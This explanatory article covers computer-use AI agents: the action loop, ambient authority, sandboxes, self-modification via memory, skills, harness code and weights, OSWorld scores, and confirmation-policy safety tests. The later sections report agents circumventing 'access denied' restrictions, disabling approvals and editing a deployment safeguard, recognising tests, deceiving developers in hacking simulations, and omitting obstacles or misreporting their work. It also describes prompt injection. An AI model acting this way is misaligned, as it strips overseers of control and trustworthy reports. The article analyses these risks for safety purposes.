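# Risks of language models that control a computer and write code to extend themselves

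## How a language model operates a computer and changes its own tools

A computer-use agent is a language model that operates a computer in a loop. It receives a screenshot, outputs an instruction such as a click or a line of typing, receives a new screenshot, and repeats this until the task is done. On its own, a language model only turns text and images into text. It becomes an agent through the harness, an ordinary program that passes it observations, carries out its instructions, and holds its prompts, tools and permissions. People use these agents to fill in forms, copy figures between programs, test software and tidy files. Many agents also write code, and some save that code for later or use it to change the harness.

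A single mistake or hostile web page can do more damage when an agent controls a computer. If the agent can also extend itself, a change it makes to itself can remain after the task ends. An agent with both abilities can, at least in principle, use its control of the computer to extend itself, because its notes and code are files.

In 2023 hobbyist programs such as Auto-GPT and BabyAGI put OpenAI's models in a loop and had them write and work through their own to-do lists, entirely in text. They often repeated steps without making progress. Voyager, a research agent from the same year that played Minecraft, saved the small programs it wrote and reused them. Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) announced a public beta of screen control for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 22 October 2024. Anthropic argued in *Developing a computer use model* that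 computer use mainly makes it easier for a model to apply skills it already has, so it was better to release it early and meet the safety problems while models were still fairly weak, which they no longer are. OpenAI followed on 23 January 2025 with Operator, a web-browsing agent for its US Pro subscribers, described in *Computer-Using Agent* (2025). Computer use became a common feature in 2026. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 with computer use built in on 5 March, according to AlgeriaTech's *The Model That Wants Your Mouse*. GitHub (2026) added a preview to Copilot, its coding assistant, on 1 October. Google brought computer use to its Gemini app for Mac on 19 November, as Friedman announced in *Let Gemini tackle repetitive chores on your Mac* (2026). That version is for paying subscribers and works across files, programs and websites in a background window, Levytam reported in *Gemini for Mac Can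 Now Use Desktop Apps and Websites for You* (2026).

### One turn of the loop

*Computer use tool*, Anthropic's manual for developers, describes the cycle. The developer sends the model a request, such as saving a picture of a cat to the desktop, along with the set of 17 available actions, which includes `screenshot`, `left_click` and `type`. The model outputs structured text that gives the name of an action and its details, for instance a left click at the point [512, 742], measured in pixels across and down. This text has no effect on the computer until the harness reads it and performs the click. The harness then returns the result, which is an image if the action was a screenshot and otherwise a word such as "OK". The model outputs its next action, and the loop continues until it outputs plain text instead.

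OpenAI's *Computer use*, a developer guide from 2026, describes the harness as the hands on the keyboard and mouse. This division of labour matters for safety because every action the model chooses passes through the harness, which can refuse it or ask the user first. But models now often return several actions at once, such as a click, some typing and a screenshot, which the harness runs in order until one fails. Such a batch can complete a multi-step operation in one turn, so Anthropic tells developers who want human approval to check before each action in the batch.

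The model can receive the contents of the screen as a screenshot or as an accessibility tree, a structured list of the buttons, fields and labels on the screen that operating systems and browsers maintain for screen readers. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, notes that the tree lets an agent find and operate these elements precisely. But the tree is mostly unreliable, which keeps it from being the obvious choice. *HIDAgent* (Bigham, 2026) cites earlier studies that found at least one error in this data on over 90% of iPhone screens, Android screens and web pages in each case.

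A model can use screenshots to operate anything with a display, but it has to find the buttons itself. Anthropic found in 2024 that training Claude to count pixels accurately was critical, because without this skill the model struggled to give mouse commands. Clicks can also miss if the harness shrinks the screenshot before sending it and doesn't scale the model's coordinates back up. The model sees only a series of still images, which Anthropic compares to a flipbook, so it misses any warning that appears and disappears between two screenshots.

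Research set-ups often allow both kinds of input. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop in OSWorld, a desktop benchmark discussed in the next section. Agents receive screenshots, accessibility trees or screenshots with marked-up elements. They return short lines of Python, such as `click(412, 318)` or `hotkey('ctrl', 's')`, for PyAutoGUI, a library that moves the mouse and presses keys.

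### Renaming a file, by cursor and by command

Suppose a user asks an agent to rename `scan0042.pdf` to `lease.pdf`. With the cursor, on a Windows or typical Linux desktop, it goes roughly like this:

1. The harness sends a screenshot of the open folder.
2. The model returns `click(412, 318)`, the middle of the file's icon.
3. The model returns `press('f2')`, which opens the name for editing, then `write('lease')` and `press('enter')`.
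4. The harness sends a fresh screenshot, and the model checks that the new name is there.

With a shell, the text window in which users type commands to the operating system, the whole job is one line: `mv scan0042.pdf lease.pdf`.

Renaming a file with the cursor can fail in more ways than renaming it with a command. If a download finishes between steps 1 and 2 and the folder re-sorts itself, the click selects a neighbouring file and the agent renames that one. Chen and colleagues describe this type of failure, in which a small error in the coordinates or a short delay can make a sound plan end in a wrong click. The command avoids this error because it identifies the file by name.

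Now suppose the folder already contains a `lease.pdf`. A file manager will normally warn the user before replacing it. By default, the `mv` command replaces the old file without warning and doesn't move it to the trash, so the rename also deletes a file. Under OpenAI's guide, a user can approve moving and renaming files in advance, in the original request, but deleting data needs a fresh confirmation every time. An agent that checks only the type of command would treat this one as a rename and could delete the old file without asking for that confirmation.

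Chen and colleagues write that mouse and keyboard actions are the most universal, while commands and code are quicker and easier to log. But a mistake in a command or code can do more damage because one line can do so much. For example, replacing the file name with a pattern can make a similar line move a whole folder. A single click can also be dangerous, since clicking "Confirm" can erase a disk.

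In practice, agents combine screen control with code. Anthropic notes that Claude typically uses a shell and a text editor alongside the screen. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI now recommends code execution over its own click-and-type tool. In a single call, the model can write a script that moves the mouse and includes loops and conditions. A safeguard that checked clicks one by one must now either judge the script before it runs or enforce limits in the environment where the script runs. OpenAI relies on that environment, which the developer supplies, to apply permission rules.

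### Why a screen is different from a list of tools

Before computer use, a developer who wanted a model to take actions gave it a fixed list of functions, such as reading the calendar, looking up an order or opening a support ticket. Each function relied on a programming interface (API), a set of commands that a service offers to other programs, and someone had to write the code to connect to it. The service usually issued a key for the connection, and could cancel the key or limit it to reading, for example. The list also limited what the model could do, so a model with no function for sending money could not send it. Anthropic described computer use in 2024 as a reversal of this approach, because the model could now adapt to existing tools instead of developers making tools to fit the model.

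A model that can use a screen can operate any program that has a window, which is the feature's selling point. GitHub advertises it for older software that has no API or command line, and OpenAI's *Computer Use Agents in Daytona Sandboxes* (2026) opens with the dashboards and admin panels where plenty of useful work is still done. But the owner of an admin panel built it for people with a password and never decided to give an AI system access. The page checks only that the user is logged in, so an agent using a logged-in browser can operate it too.

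Bigham implemented the idea in hardware with HIDAgent, a device made of three off-the-shelf parts that together cost less than $30. One part captures the video signal from the target computer or phone. Another, a $4 microcontroller, plugs into the target and registers as an ordinary mouse and keyboard. The agent runs on a different computer, and the target needs no new software. Bigham had to add pauses of around a tenth of a second between commands, because the devices mishandled input that came faster than any person's. Bigham's aims are benign (accessibility, and research on phones that don't allow outside agents), but the method is general, because a program receives the same input whether a person or an agent clicks.

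The owner of the machine still has a say in whether a model can operate it. The iPhone in Bigham's tests needed two accessibility settings switched on first, and the Android phone asked for permission to share its screen. Software agents need similar permissions. On a Mac, Copilot needs the system's permission to record the screen and control other programs, and GitHub has it ask before it takes over each application, unless the user has chosen to always allow that one. The owner of the program or website that the model operates mostly has no say, although under the old arrangement that owner issued the key.

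An agent can have access to a computer but lack the skill to use it well. The agents that Bigham connected to the device could suggest and complete some steps of simple tasks, but they were poor at hitting the right spot on large desktop screens.

### Ambient authority

An agent that works through someone's desktop inherits all of that person's access, even if its task is only to rename a PDF. This inherited access is its ambient authority. *TClone* (Huang, Asch and colleagues, 2026) lists what it typically includes: browser cookies that keep accounts logged in, keys to remote servers, access tokens for online services, private files, and connections to an employer's internal systems.

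They also measured the surplus, using desktop tasks from OSWorld. They counted files and system calls (requests a program makes to the core of the operating system, for example to open a file or send data over a network). The unrestricted machine exposed more than 400 different system calls and over 100,000 files. The tasks used about a quarter of those calls and orders of magnitude fewer files than the total.

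The file count is more informative than the system call count, because any quarter of the system calls that lets a browser run will include those for reading files, writing files and sending data, which is most of what an attack or a serious mistake requires. Neither number measures how sensitive the unused part is. A benchmark machine holds no personal documents such as tax returns, while on a real laptop a few files may matter more than the other hundred thousand combined.

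When Huang and colleagues recorded people doing the same tasks, the people also used only a small part of the machine. Everyone works with far more access than the task requires, but an agent may obey instructions in a web page it reads, which a person usually wouldn't. Indirect prompt injection is an attack in which someone plants instructions in content that the agent reads, such as a web page, an email or a file, to redirect what it does. This works because the user's request and the contents of the screen both reach the model as text and images, and the model has to work out which instructions have authority. Anthropic acknowledges in its manual that Claude will sometimes follow commands it finds in content even when they conflict with the user's instructions. The company trains the model to resist and runs automatic classifiers over the screenshots, but still tells developers to keep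 sensitive data away from the agent. What an attacker gains from a successful injection depends on the agent's ambient authority, and ranges from little with a bare browser to potentially everything on the list above with someone's logged-in desktop.

The usual precaution is a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit what the agent can affect. Anthropic's reference version runs a virtual display, a light Linux desktop and a few applications inside a container, which is a walled-off portion of a machine. OSWorld runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. These environments are safe largely because they contain none of the user's files or accounts, which also makes them inconvenient. Huang and colleagues compare the options. A cloud workspace protects the user's computer, but the user has to move files and accounts there. A second computer also contains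 the damage, but it requires extra hardware and is cut off from the user's actual work. Running the agent on the user's everyday computer keeps files and accounts at hand but puts them all at risk. Even in a sandbox, if the user logs in to an email account, the agent can use that account.

TClone copies a live desktop, including its open windows, into a separate branch where the agent works. The user then keeps or discards the result. Each branch can use only a restricted set of files and system calls, based on recordings of which ones are used when a person runs the same application. The researchers acknowledge that these recordings are incomplete because agents run scripts that people don't, and that tasks like installing software or changing system settings need separate rules. TClone also can't undo an email or a payment, so for effects outside the machine it offers restricted networking,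 a delay or a request for approval.

### Four levels of self-modification

An agent may also be able to change itself, because its notes, its tools and the program that runs it are files, often stored on the machine it operates. In Anthropic's reference version, the loop program runs inside the same container as the desktop. That layout protects the host computer but does not by itself separate the agent from its own harness. Bigham's arrangement does separate them, more or less by accident, because the agent runs on one computer and operates another.

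An agent modifies itself when it changes anything that will govern its later behaviour. It can do this at four levels: memory, skills, harness code and weights. The agent that renamed the lease can illustrate all four.

The lightest change an agent can make to itself is to its memory. After the job, the agent writes in a text file that this user names contracts by type, without dates. The harness feeds that file back to the model at the start of later sessions, so the note affects the model's behaviour although no code has changed. The note lasts until someone edits or deletes it. The user needs no expertise to notice it, but has to make a habit of reading the file. A false note looks just like a true one, and if an attacker got an instruction into the file, the model would receive it in every session that loads the file.

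A skill is a stored set of instructions or code that the agent can load later for a kind of task. Here the agent might save a script that renames every scan in a folder using the `mv` command, so the script could also overwrite files silently. It stays until someone removes it, and may go unused for months until a similar request comes up. People also share skills, so a flawed one can end up on machines whose owners never saw the agent write it. A programmer who read the script would probably spot the problem, but a user who looks only at the renamed files would find out when an old one was missing. OpenClaw, a personal agent discussed in its own section below, writes skills for itself.

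At the level of harness code, the agent edits the program that runs it, including the standing prompt, the list of tools, the routine that retries a failed click, and the check that asks for confirmation before a file is overwritten. The edit affects every task from the next start onwards, until someone restores the old version. Developers who keep a record of every change to the code would see the edit if they looked and the agent couldn't write to the record. An ordinary user might notice only that the agent asks for confirmation less often. The harness usually keeps the log of what the agent did, so an agent that can edit the harness may also be able to edit the log. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a research system covered in a later section, rewrites its own code at this level.

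The levels do not rank changes by danger. If the harness leaves a confirmation rule to the model's judgement, the line "The user has approved all deletions in advance" in memory could disable the rule about as well as an edit to the code behind it.

The last level is the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. To change them, the agent would have to collect examples, perhaps logs of its own renaming sessions, train the model further on them, and replace the old model with the new one. An agent built on a downloadable model could do this with enough computing power, but one built on a closed commercial model can't do it from a user's laptop, because the weights are on the company's servers. The change lasts for as long as anyone runs that version of the model, and it applies in any harness that loads it. Reading the weights wouldn't reveal a new tendency to overwrite files, because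 no single number among the billions corresponds to it. Testers would have to detect it from the model's behaviour or with research tools for examining its internals. The training run is easier to detect than the change it produces, because it occupies expensive processors, often for hours, and leaves a large new file behind.

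## OSWorld: how well agents operate a computer

How much good or harm an agent can do with a user's access depends on how well it operates the computer. The usual measure is OSWorld, a benchmark that Xie and colleagues released in 2024. It has 369 tasks on a working Ubuntu Linux desktop, in ordinary programs such as the Chrome browser, the LibreOffice office suite and the Thunderbird email client.

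Suppose the renaming job from the previous section were an OSWorld task. The harness would start a virtual machine with `scan0042.pdf` in the folder and give the agent the instruction. The agent would work until it reported it was done or ran out of steps. A script specific to that task would then check for a file called `lease.pdf` with the right contents and record a pass or a fail. The script checks only the final state, so the agent can rename the file with either the cursor or a command. It gets no credit for finishing half the job.

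### From 12% to 83.5%

In the original tests, the best model completed about 12% of the tasks and people about 72%. Anthropic's first computer-use model reached 14.9% in October 2024, working from screenshots alone, and the model behind OpenAI's Operator reached 38.1% three months later. GPT-5.5, from spring 2026, scored 78.7%, according to gentic.news' *GPT-5.5*. *OSWORLD 2.0*, a June 2026 paper by XLANG Lab, the group behind OSWorld, and its collaborators, cites 83.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and introduces a harder version of the benchmark.

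Both 2026 scores come from OSWorld-Verified, a July 2025 rebuild that fixed more than 300 bugs in the tasks, but the 72% for people comes from the old version. People would presumably also have done better without the bugs. Agents probably do beat ordinary users on these short tasks, but by less than the 11-point gap in scores.

The rebuilt benchmark still contains errors. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, re-examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures, 57 of them from OSWorld-Verified. Two language models judged every run from its screenshots and actions. Two groups of people then independently reviewed 104 of the runs, including all 74 on which the models disagreed about the verdict or the type of failure. The researchers concluded that 15.3% of the failure verdicts were wrong (95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22%). In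 most of these cases, the agent had done the task in a way that the scoring script didn't accept. In the rest, the task was broken. For example, one OSWorld task required the agent to report the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery.

For OSWorld alone, the share was 17.5%, or ten runs. If the same share applied to Claude Opus 4.8's failures, its true score would be about 86%. The share should also grow as agents improve, because they will fail fewer of the possible tasks but still fail the impossible ones. So an honest agent can't score 100%, and a gap of a point or two between leading models is only weak evidence that one is better.

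Dong and colleagues sampled only failures, so their study doesn't measure how often a script passes a run it should have failed. Such errors matter more for safety because they can give a harmful run a good score.

### Workflows of an hour and a half

OSWorld 2.0 has 108 tasks, and the median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours of active work, compared with about two minutes in the original. Claude Opus 4.7 needed an average of 318 tool calls per task, while agents needed about 30 in the original.

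In one task, the agent has to file an expense claim by following a tutorial in a PDF. It must work through an outdated reimbursement portal, pick the correct amount out of messy receipts, and trace the order through an email account and a bank account. An employee detail that the form requires appears only in an old report. Partway through, a new email changes the task. The records also contain an inconsistency that the agent can't resolve alone, so it should ask the user, who is simulated by a program. Then it has to review and submit the claim. To make such tasks repeatable, XLANG Lab runs its own copies of 31 web services, including email, banking and team chat.

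The grading is also finer, with an average of about 27 checkpoints per task. Scripts assess most of them, and a language model judges the rest, such as whether an email suits its context. Each agent gets two scores, the share of tasks it completes in full and a partial score that gives credit for each checkpoint it meets.

With up to 500 steps per task, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of the tasks and scored 54.8% with partial credit, so it earned an average of about 43% of the points on the tasks it did not complete. GPT-5.5 levelled off near 13% full completion, using less than a fifth as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as Opus.

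The agents could click and write code well enough, but they forgot constraints in the instructions, missed messages that arrived while they were working, guessed when they should have asked the user, and skipped the final check. They spent under 7% of their budget finding and repairing their own errors. Dong and colleagues found a similar pattern in shorter tasks, where bad plans and missing checks caused more of the genuine failures than misplaced clicks did.

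These tasks may not closely resemble professional work. About 90% of them came from a small group of trained annotators, who learned the software from YouTube tutorials, documentation and their own experiments. An accountant might object to some of the tasks, or to what counts as a correct answer.

### Per-step reliability over 30 and 318 steps

Compounding errors account for part of the drop from 83.5% to 20.6%. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, errors are independent, and a single wrong step ruins the task, the agent completes a task of *n* steps with probability *p*ⁿ.

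| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of completing 30 steps | Chance of completing 318 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 74% | 4% |
| 99.4% | 83% | 15% |
| 99.9% | 97% | 73% |

The middle row roughly matches Claude Opus 4.8. A reliability of 99.4% per step reproduces its score on the short tasks and predicts about 15% on the long ones, not far from the 20.6% that XLANG Lab measured. The fit is partly luck, because the figure of 318 is another model's average and the new tasks are harder as well as longer.

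The formula's weakest assumption is that every wrong step makes the task fail. If a click opens the wrong menu, the agent can press Escape and try again. If an agent gets 1% of its steps wrong but notices and repairs nine out of ten of these errors, only one step in a thousand leaves a lasting error. Repairs therefore raise its chance of completing 318 steps from 4% to about 73% (ignoring the extra steps they take), even though its clicking is no more accurate. This is why it matters that agents spend so little of their budget on repairs.

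Errors aren't independent. An agent that misreads the expense policy at step 5 can carry out the next 300 steps correctly and still file a wrong claim. Some errors, such as a mistaken payment, also can't be undone.

### Why 72.6% isn't comparable with 20.6%

OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the model of that name a partial score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0. The comparable score from June was 54.8%, so the gain over three months was about 18 points. The 20.6% from June is a success rate, so it can't be compared with the 72.6%. The 18-point gain is approximate, because OpenAI used a later version of the benchmark and only the tasks that work without internet access.

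OpenAI's results table gives no full-completion rate for OSWorld 2.0, and the rate can't be reliably inferred from the partial score. An agent that missed one of 27 equally weighted checkpoints in every task would get a partial score of 96% without completing any task. If Astra earned 43% of the points on the tasks it failed to complete, as Claude Opus 4.8 did, then it completed about half of the tasks. If it earned 60%, it completed under a third.

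On the same subset, OpenAI listed 65.7% for its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 70.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, so Astra's lead over its rival was small. Astra gained more in speed, taking roughly 40 minutes per task in OpenAI's simulations, against 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters that the model fills out forms and navigates web pages "often at superhuman speed" (Fortune, 2026). Forty minutes is well under the 1.6 hours that a skilled person needs for the median task in the full set, but the human figure assumes that the person completes the task, which Astra does not always do.

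The 72.6% probably understates what the best agents can do now. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, advertises better computer use in the next generation of both models. Progress on other long screen-based tasks has also been fast. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI capabilities, has models play the card-based strategy game Slay the Spire by clicking on the screen. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October that the leading models had gone in six months from struggling to win at all to winning over 90% of games at the base difficulty. At the hardest difficulty, GPT-6 Astra won 17% of games, while top human players win an estimated 85%.

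### Epoch AI's own office work

Epoch AI also tested models on tasks from its own staff's work, so outsiders did not invent them. It gave six models 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and planning experiments. Each model got its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background information as a new employee would get. Each model had one attempt at each task, without human help.

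In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (October 2026) reported that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements Epoch sets for its employees. The researchers count that as failure, because every piece of work would have needed revision or rejection, and someone would have had to find the mistakes first. Some mistakes were hard to spot. For example, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models.

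In November Epoch tested six models again, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. None of them met the employee standard, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

Eleven tasks at one employer are a small sample, and managers send back plenty of human drafts too. The test covers judgement and taste as much as computer skill. But the range of work that models can do is growing. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

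### What the scores mean for risk

The best agent in 2024 failed seven out of every eight tasks, which made it mostly a nuisance. Few people would have trusted it with a bank account, and if an attacker had taken it over, it would probably have got stuck on the attacker's task too. A more capable agent makes fewer clumsy mistakes, so users give it longer tasks and more accounts, and watch it less. It can also complete a mistaken or malicious plan.

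Today's agents can get far into a long task but often fail to finish it correctly. In the expense example, an agent that guesses instead of asking can still reach the submit button, and the employer may then pay the wrong amount. A failed two-minute task usually leaves one file or setting wrong, but a failed workflow can leave changes in several systems, and someone has to trace them all.

The simple formula is better for estimating the risk of irreversible harm than the chance of completing a task, because the agent can't undo such harm. Suppose an agent has a one in 10,000 chance of taking a destructive action at each step. Over 318 steps, the chance of at least one such action is about 3%, which a user might accept. Over a hundred tasks of that length, it rises to about 96%.

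A completion score can miss this harm. If the folder in the renaming task had already held a `lease.pdf`, an agent using the `mv` command would have overwritten that file and still passed, because the script checks only for a file with the right name and contents. A developer can add a check for the old file, but only if they anticipate the problem. XLANG Lab searched its tasks for a related flaw, in which an agent earns credit without doing what the user asked. For example, a script that checks only the waypoints of a walking route would also accept a driving route. The lab covers safety-sensitive actions in separate reports, and OpenAI has its own benchmark for unsafe computer use. Harm therefore lowers the 20.6% or 72.6% score only if it also causes a checkpoint to fail.

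## When an agent should stop and ask: the safety tests of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI also tests directly for harm that a completion score can miss. For the release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it had the model work in realistic email, messaging, browsing, project-management and sales software, and counted how often the agent did something it shouldn't have. OpenAI reported the results in the system card, the document on a model's abilities and safety that accompanies its release. The tests are deliberately adversarial, with ambiguous instructions, similar resources and complicated permissions, but every task can be completed safely.

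As an invented but similar example, suppose a user asks an agent to email `lease.pdf` to Sam, and the address book lists one Sam at the letting agency and another who is the user's customer. An agent that picks the customer has leaked a private document, even though it did more or less what the user typed. It is safer to look for earlier emails about the lease or ask the user.

OpenAI ran the tests with and without a confirmation policy, a set of instructions for when the model must pause and get the user's approval, for example before making a purchase or sending certain messages. The policy is on by default for users.

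| Bad outcomes (%) | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 18.8 | 3.4 | 8.0 | 3.0 |
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0 | 6.8 | 7.4 | 4.3 |
| Data sent where it shouldn't go | 14.1 | 4.3 | 8.8 | 4.5 |
| Unauthorised messages to outsiders | 12.9 | 1.7 | 8.4 | 1.4 |
| Weakened security | 8.1 | 0.0 | 1.9 | 0.0 |
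| Destructive actions | 2.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Service disruption | 0.8 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Circumvented restrictions | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

The drop from 18.8% to 3.4% is the most impressive comparison, but the drop from 8.0% to 3.0% is closer to what users get. (The rate for transactions can exceed the overall rate only if the categories have different denominators, presumably the tests in which that harm was possible.)

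The policy helped Sol, the older model, far more than Astra. It cut Sol's unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%, while Astra's overall rate barely moved and its data leaks rose slightly. The table doesn't give the number of runs, so differences that small may be chance. With the policy, GPT-5.6 Terra, a sibling of Sol, made unauthorised transactions in 4.6% of cases and leaked data in 4.6%. These rates are almost the same as Astra's, which suggests that a page of instructions reduced these two harms in an older model nearly as much as a new generation of training did.

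The table also leaves out how many tasks the agents finished and how often they asked for approval. An agent that asked before every click would score close to zero on all eight rows but would be impractical to use.

### Access denied

OpenAI separately tested whether agents respect plainer boundaries. In the respecting-warnings test, an agent doing professional work runs into a restriction, such as an "access denied" error or a content policy, and should not try to get around it. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around the restriction in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. OpenAI built this test after Astra's training had ended, so Astra wasn't trained on it.

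The stakes were mostly low, and the test ran without the outside controls that would plausibly stop many of the workarounds. But an error message is harder to honestly misunderstand than having two contacts called Sam, and Astra still tried to get past the error about one time in five.

OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks to see how the models behave in ordinary work. Each model took over the same conversation at the same point, and another model simulated the results of its actions. An automatic monitor flagged behaviour that a reasonable user probably wouldn't expect and would strongly object to. It flagged 34 of Astra's runs (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's (0.135%). These rates are far lower than those in the workplace tests, probably largely because ordinary work contains fewer traps.

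Some of the 34 cases are more worrying than the rate. One user asked Astra to set up an hourly helper that would fix failing tests and merge the code when certain conditions were met. Astra let the helper take every available action in the connected chat, source-control and task systems, turned off approval for individual actions, and scheduled it to run. Another user wanted emergency changes deployed from an unreviewed branch of the code. A safeguard allowed deployment only from the main branch, so Astra edited the deployment script to add an exception. In both cases the agent could remove a check, and a confirmation policy is little use if the agent can launch a second agent that doesn't have to ask for confirmation.

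### Would the results hold outside the tests?

A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it, and Astra appears to recognise tests more often than its predecessor, Sol. In the replayed coding tasks, OpenAI found signs of test recognition in Astra's written reasoning in 9.6% of runs, against 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task on which either model had shown such signs, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

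That check catches only what a model writes down. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra can control its written reasoning better than Sol and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. The check is therefore weaker for Astra than for Sol.

But knowing that it is being tested doesn't necessarily make a model look better. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models' behaviour in safety tests with their behaviour in similar situations in real use. Like the respecting-warnings test, these tests were long tasks in which the agent meets a warning, restriction or obstacle. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose changed its score substantially, in one direction if the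 stated purpose was correct and in the other if it was incorrect. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly. A model might take a locked folder for a puzzle it is supposed to solve. If such mistakes are common, the 64% and 19% overstate how often these models would get around a restriction in real use.

All of this evidence comes from the company that sells the model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own test before the release, described in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). In simulated cybersecurity exercises, Astra attacked software outside the exercise more often than either of two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, and in some runs it invented identities to deceive developers. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such activity, and hacking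 exercises are very different from sales software. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that Astra stays within its limits better than earlier models in every setting.

Not every new model has been an improvement. *GPT-6.1 Astra Pulled Over Deceptive AI Behavior* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI cancelled the model's October release after internal tests found that it acted without users' permission and didn't accurately disclose what it had done. The next release, GPT-6.2, came in November in two versions, Astra and Sol. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on their system card, both did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, particularly those of agents' work. But they were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports, and the new Astra showed more signs of recognising tests. Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading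 and the challenge to grow over time, and therefore sees similar scores as falling behind.

The omitted obstacles matter especially when an agent asks for confirmation, because the user usually relies on the agent's account of the action and can't object to a problem the agent left out.

### What a question costs

Asking more often prevents errors only as long as the user reads the questions. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, one of which is harmful, and a checker flags 95% of harmful actions and 5% of harmless ones. It would interrupt the user about 51 times, and about 50 of those interruptions would be false alarms. After so many false alarms, the user has learned to approve every request, much as people have learned to dismiss cookie banners, and may well approve the harmful action without reading it, even though the record will show that they consented.

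A checker that flags fewer actions avoids this problem but generally lets more harmful actions through. Questions also delay the work. An agent that works in the background for 40 minutes is useful because the user can leave. If it stops in the third minute to ask a question, the user may come back to find nothing done.

The wording of the question also matters. If the agent asks "Send lease.pdf to Sam?", a user who is thinking of Sam the letting agent will say yes, even if the AI agent has selected a different Sam. Showing the full email address would give the user a chance to notice the mistake.

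An agent should ask rarely, when a mistake would do serious damage, and with enough detail to get an informative answer. OpenAI leaves much of this to the model, which has to interpret written rules. Researchers have also tried training models to stop at these points and putting a separate checker between the model and the screen.

### Fara-1.5 and its critical points

Microsoft trained its browser agents to recognise irreversible actions, such as completing a payment or submitting a form, which it calls critical points. The previous agent, Fara-7B, learned never to go past one. This was safe, but it meant the agent could find a flight and fill in the form but not book it. *Fara-1.5* (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes successors that ask for approval at the critical point and then finish the task.

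The agent's correct behaviour depends on whether the user has given permission for the final step, specified the task fully, and supplied the necessary personal details. The researchers wrote down what the agent should do in each of the eight possible combinations. If a user says only "book me a flight", the agent should ask for the missing details page by page, then ask for permission before submitting. If a user supplies a name, email address, phone number and topic for a contact form and adds "Submit it", the agent should fill in and submit the form without pausing. This reduces needless questions because the agent doesn't ask for information it already has.

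To produce training examples, the researchers had GPT-5.4 attempt tasks while a program played the user and answered the model's questions. They kept only the examples that passed checks for correctness, efficiency and proper behaviour at critical points. Practising irreversible actions on real websites would have meant making real purchases and sending real messages, so the researchers built working copies of six kinds of site, including email, calendars and marketplaces, and reset the database after each attempt.

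The 9-billion-parameter version completed 63.4% of tasks on Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of live websites, 29.3 percentage points more than Fara-7B. In internal user studies, people had smoother interactions and better control. But task success doesn't measure how often an agent submits something it shouldn't.

The rules allow an agent to make a purchase that the user approved before seeing the price. In one of the eight cases, a user writes "book me a flight" and adds that the agent may submit the purchase. The correct behaviour is to ask for the missing details and then buy, although the user may still not have seen the price. OpenAI requires fresh approval for each deletion, and a similar rule for purchases would close this gap.

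### CORA's threshold

A list of critical points treats a £3 coffee the same as a month's rent sent to the wrong person. *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) instead scores the risk of each action and lets the user choose how much to accept. It works on phones and leaves the agent itself unchanged.

When the agent proposes a tap, swipe or line of typing, a second model called the Guardian gives it a risk score *s* between 0 and 1, based on the user's original request, the screen, recent history and the proposed action. A score for the screen alone couldn't distinguish a tap on "Cancel" from a tap on "Confirm Transfer". If *s* is at or below a threshold *τ*, the action goes ahead. Otherwise a third model, the Diagnostician, recommends asking the user, having the agent reconsider, or aborting. To defend against prompt injection, the Guardian and the Diagnostician both follow the user's original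 request and treat text on the screen as evidence rather than instructions.

The statistical part is the choice of *τ*. The researchers take *n* past actions that they have labelled harmful or harmless, and define a loss for each:

*L*(*τ*) = 1 if the action is harmful and *s* ≤ *τ*, and 0 otherwise.

The loss is therefore 1 when CORA would have let a harmful action through. The user sets a risk budget *α*, and CORA takes the highest threshold that satisfies

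(*L*₁(*τ*) + *L*₂(*τ*) + … + *L*ₙ(*τ*) + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ *α*.

The guarantee is that the expected loss on the next action is also within the budget:

E[*L*ₙ₊₁(*τ*)] ≤ *α*.

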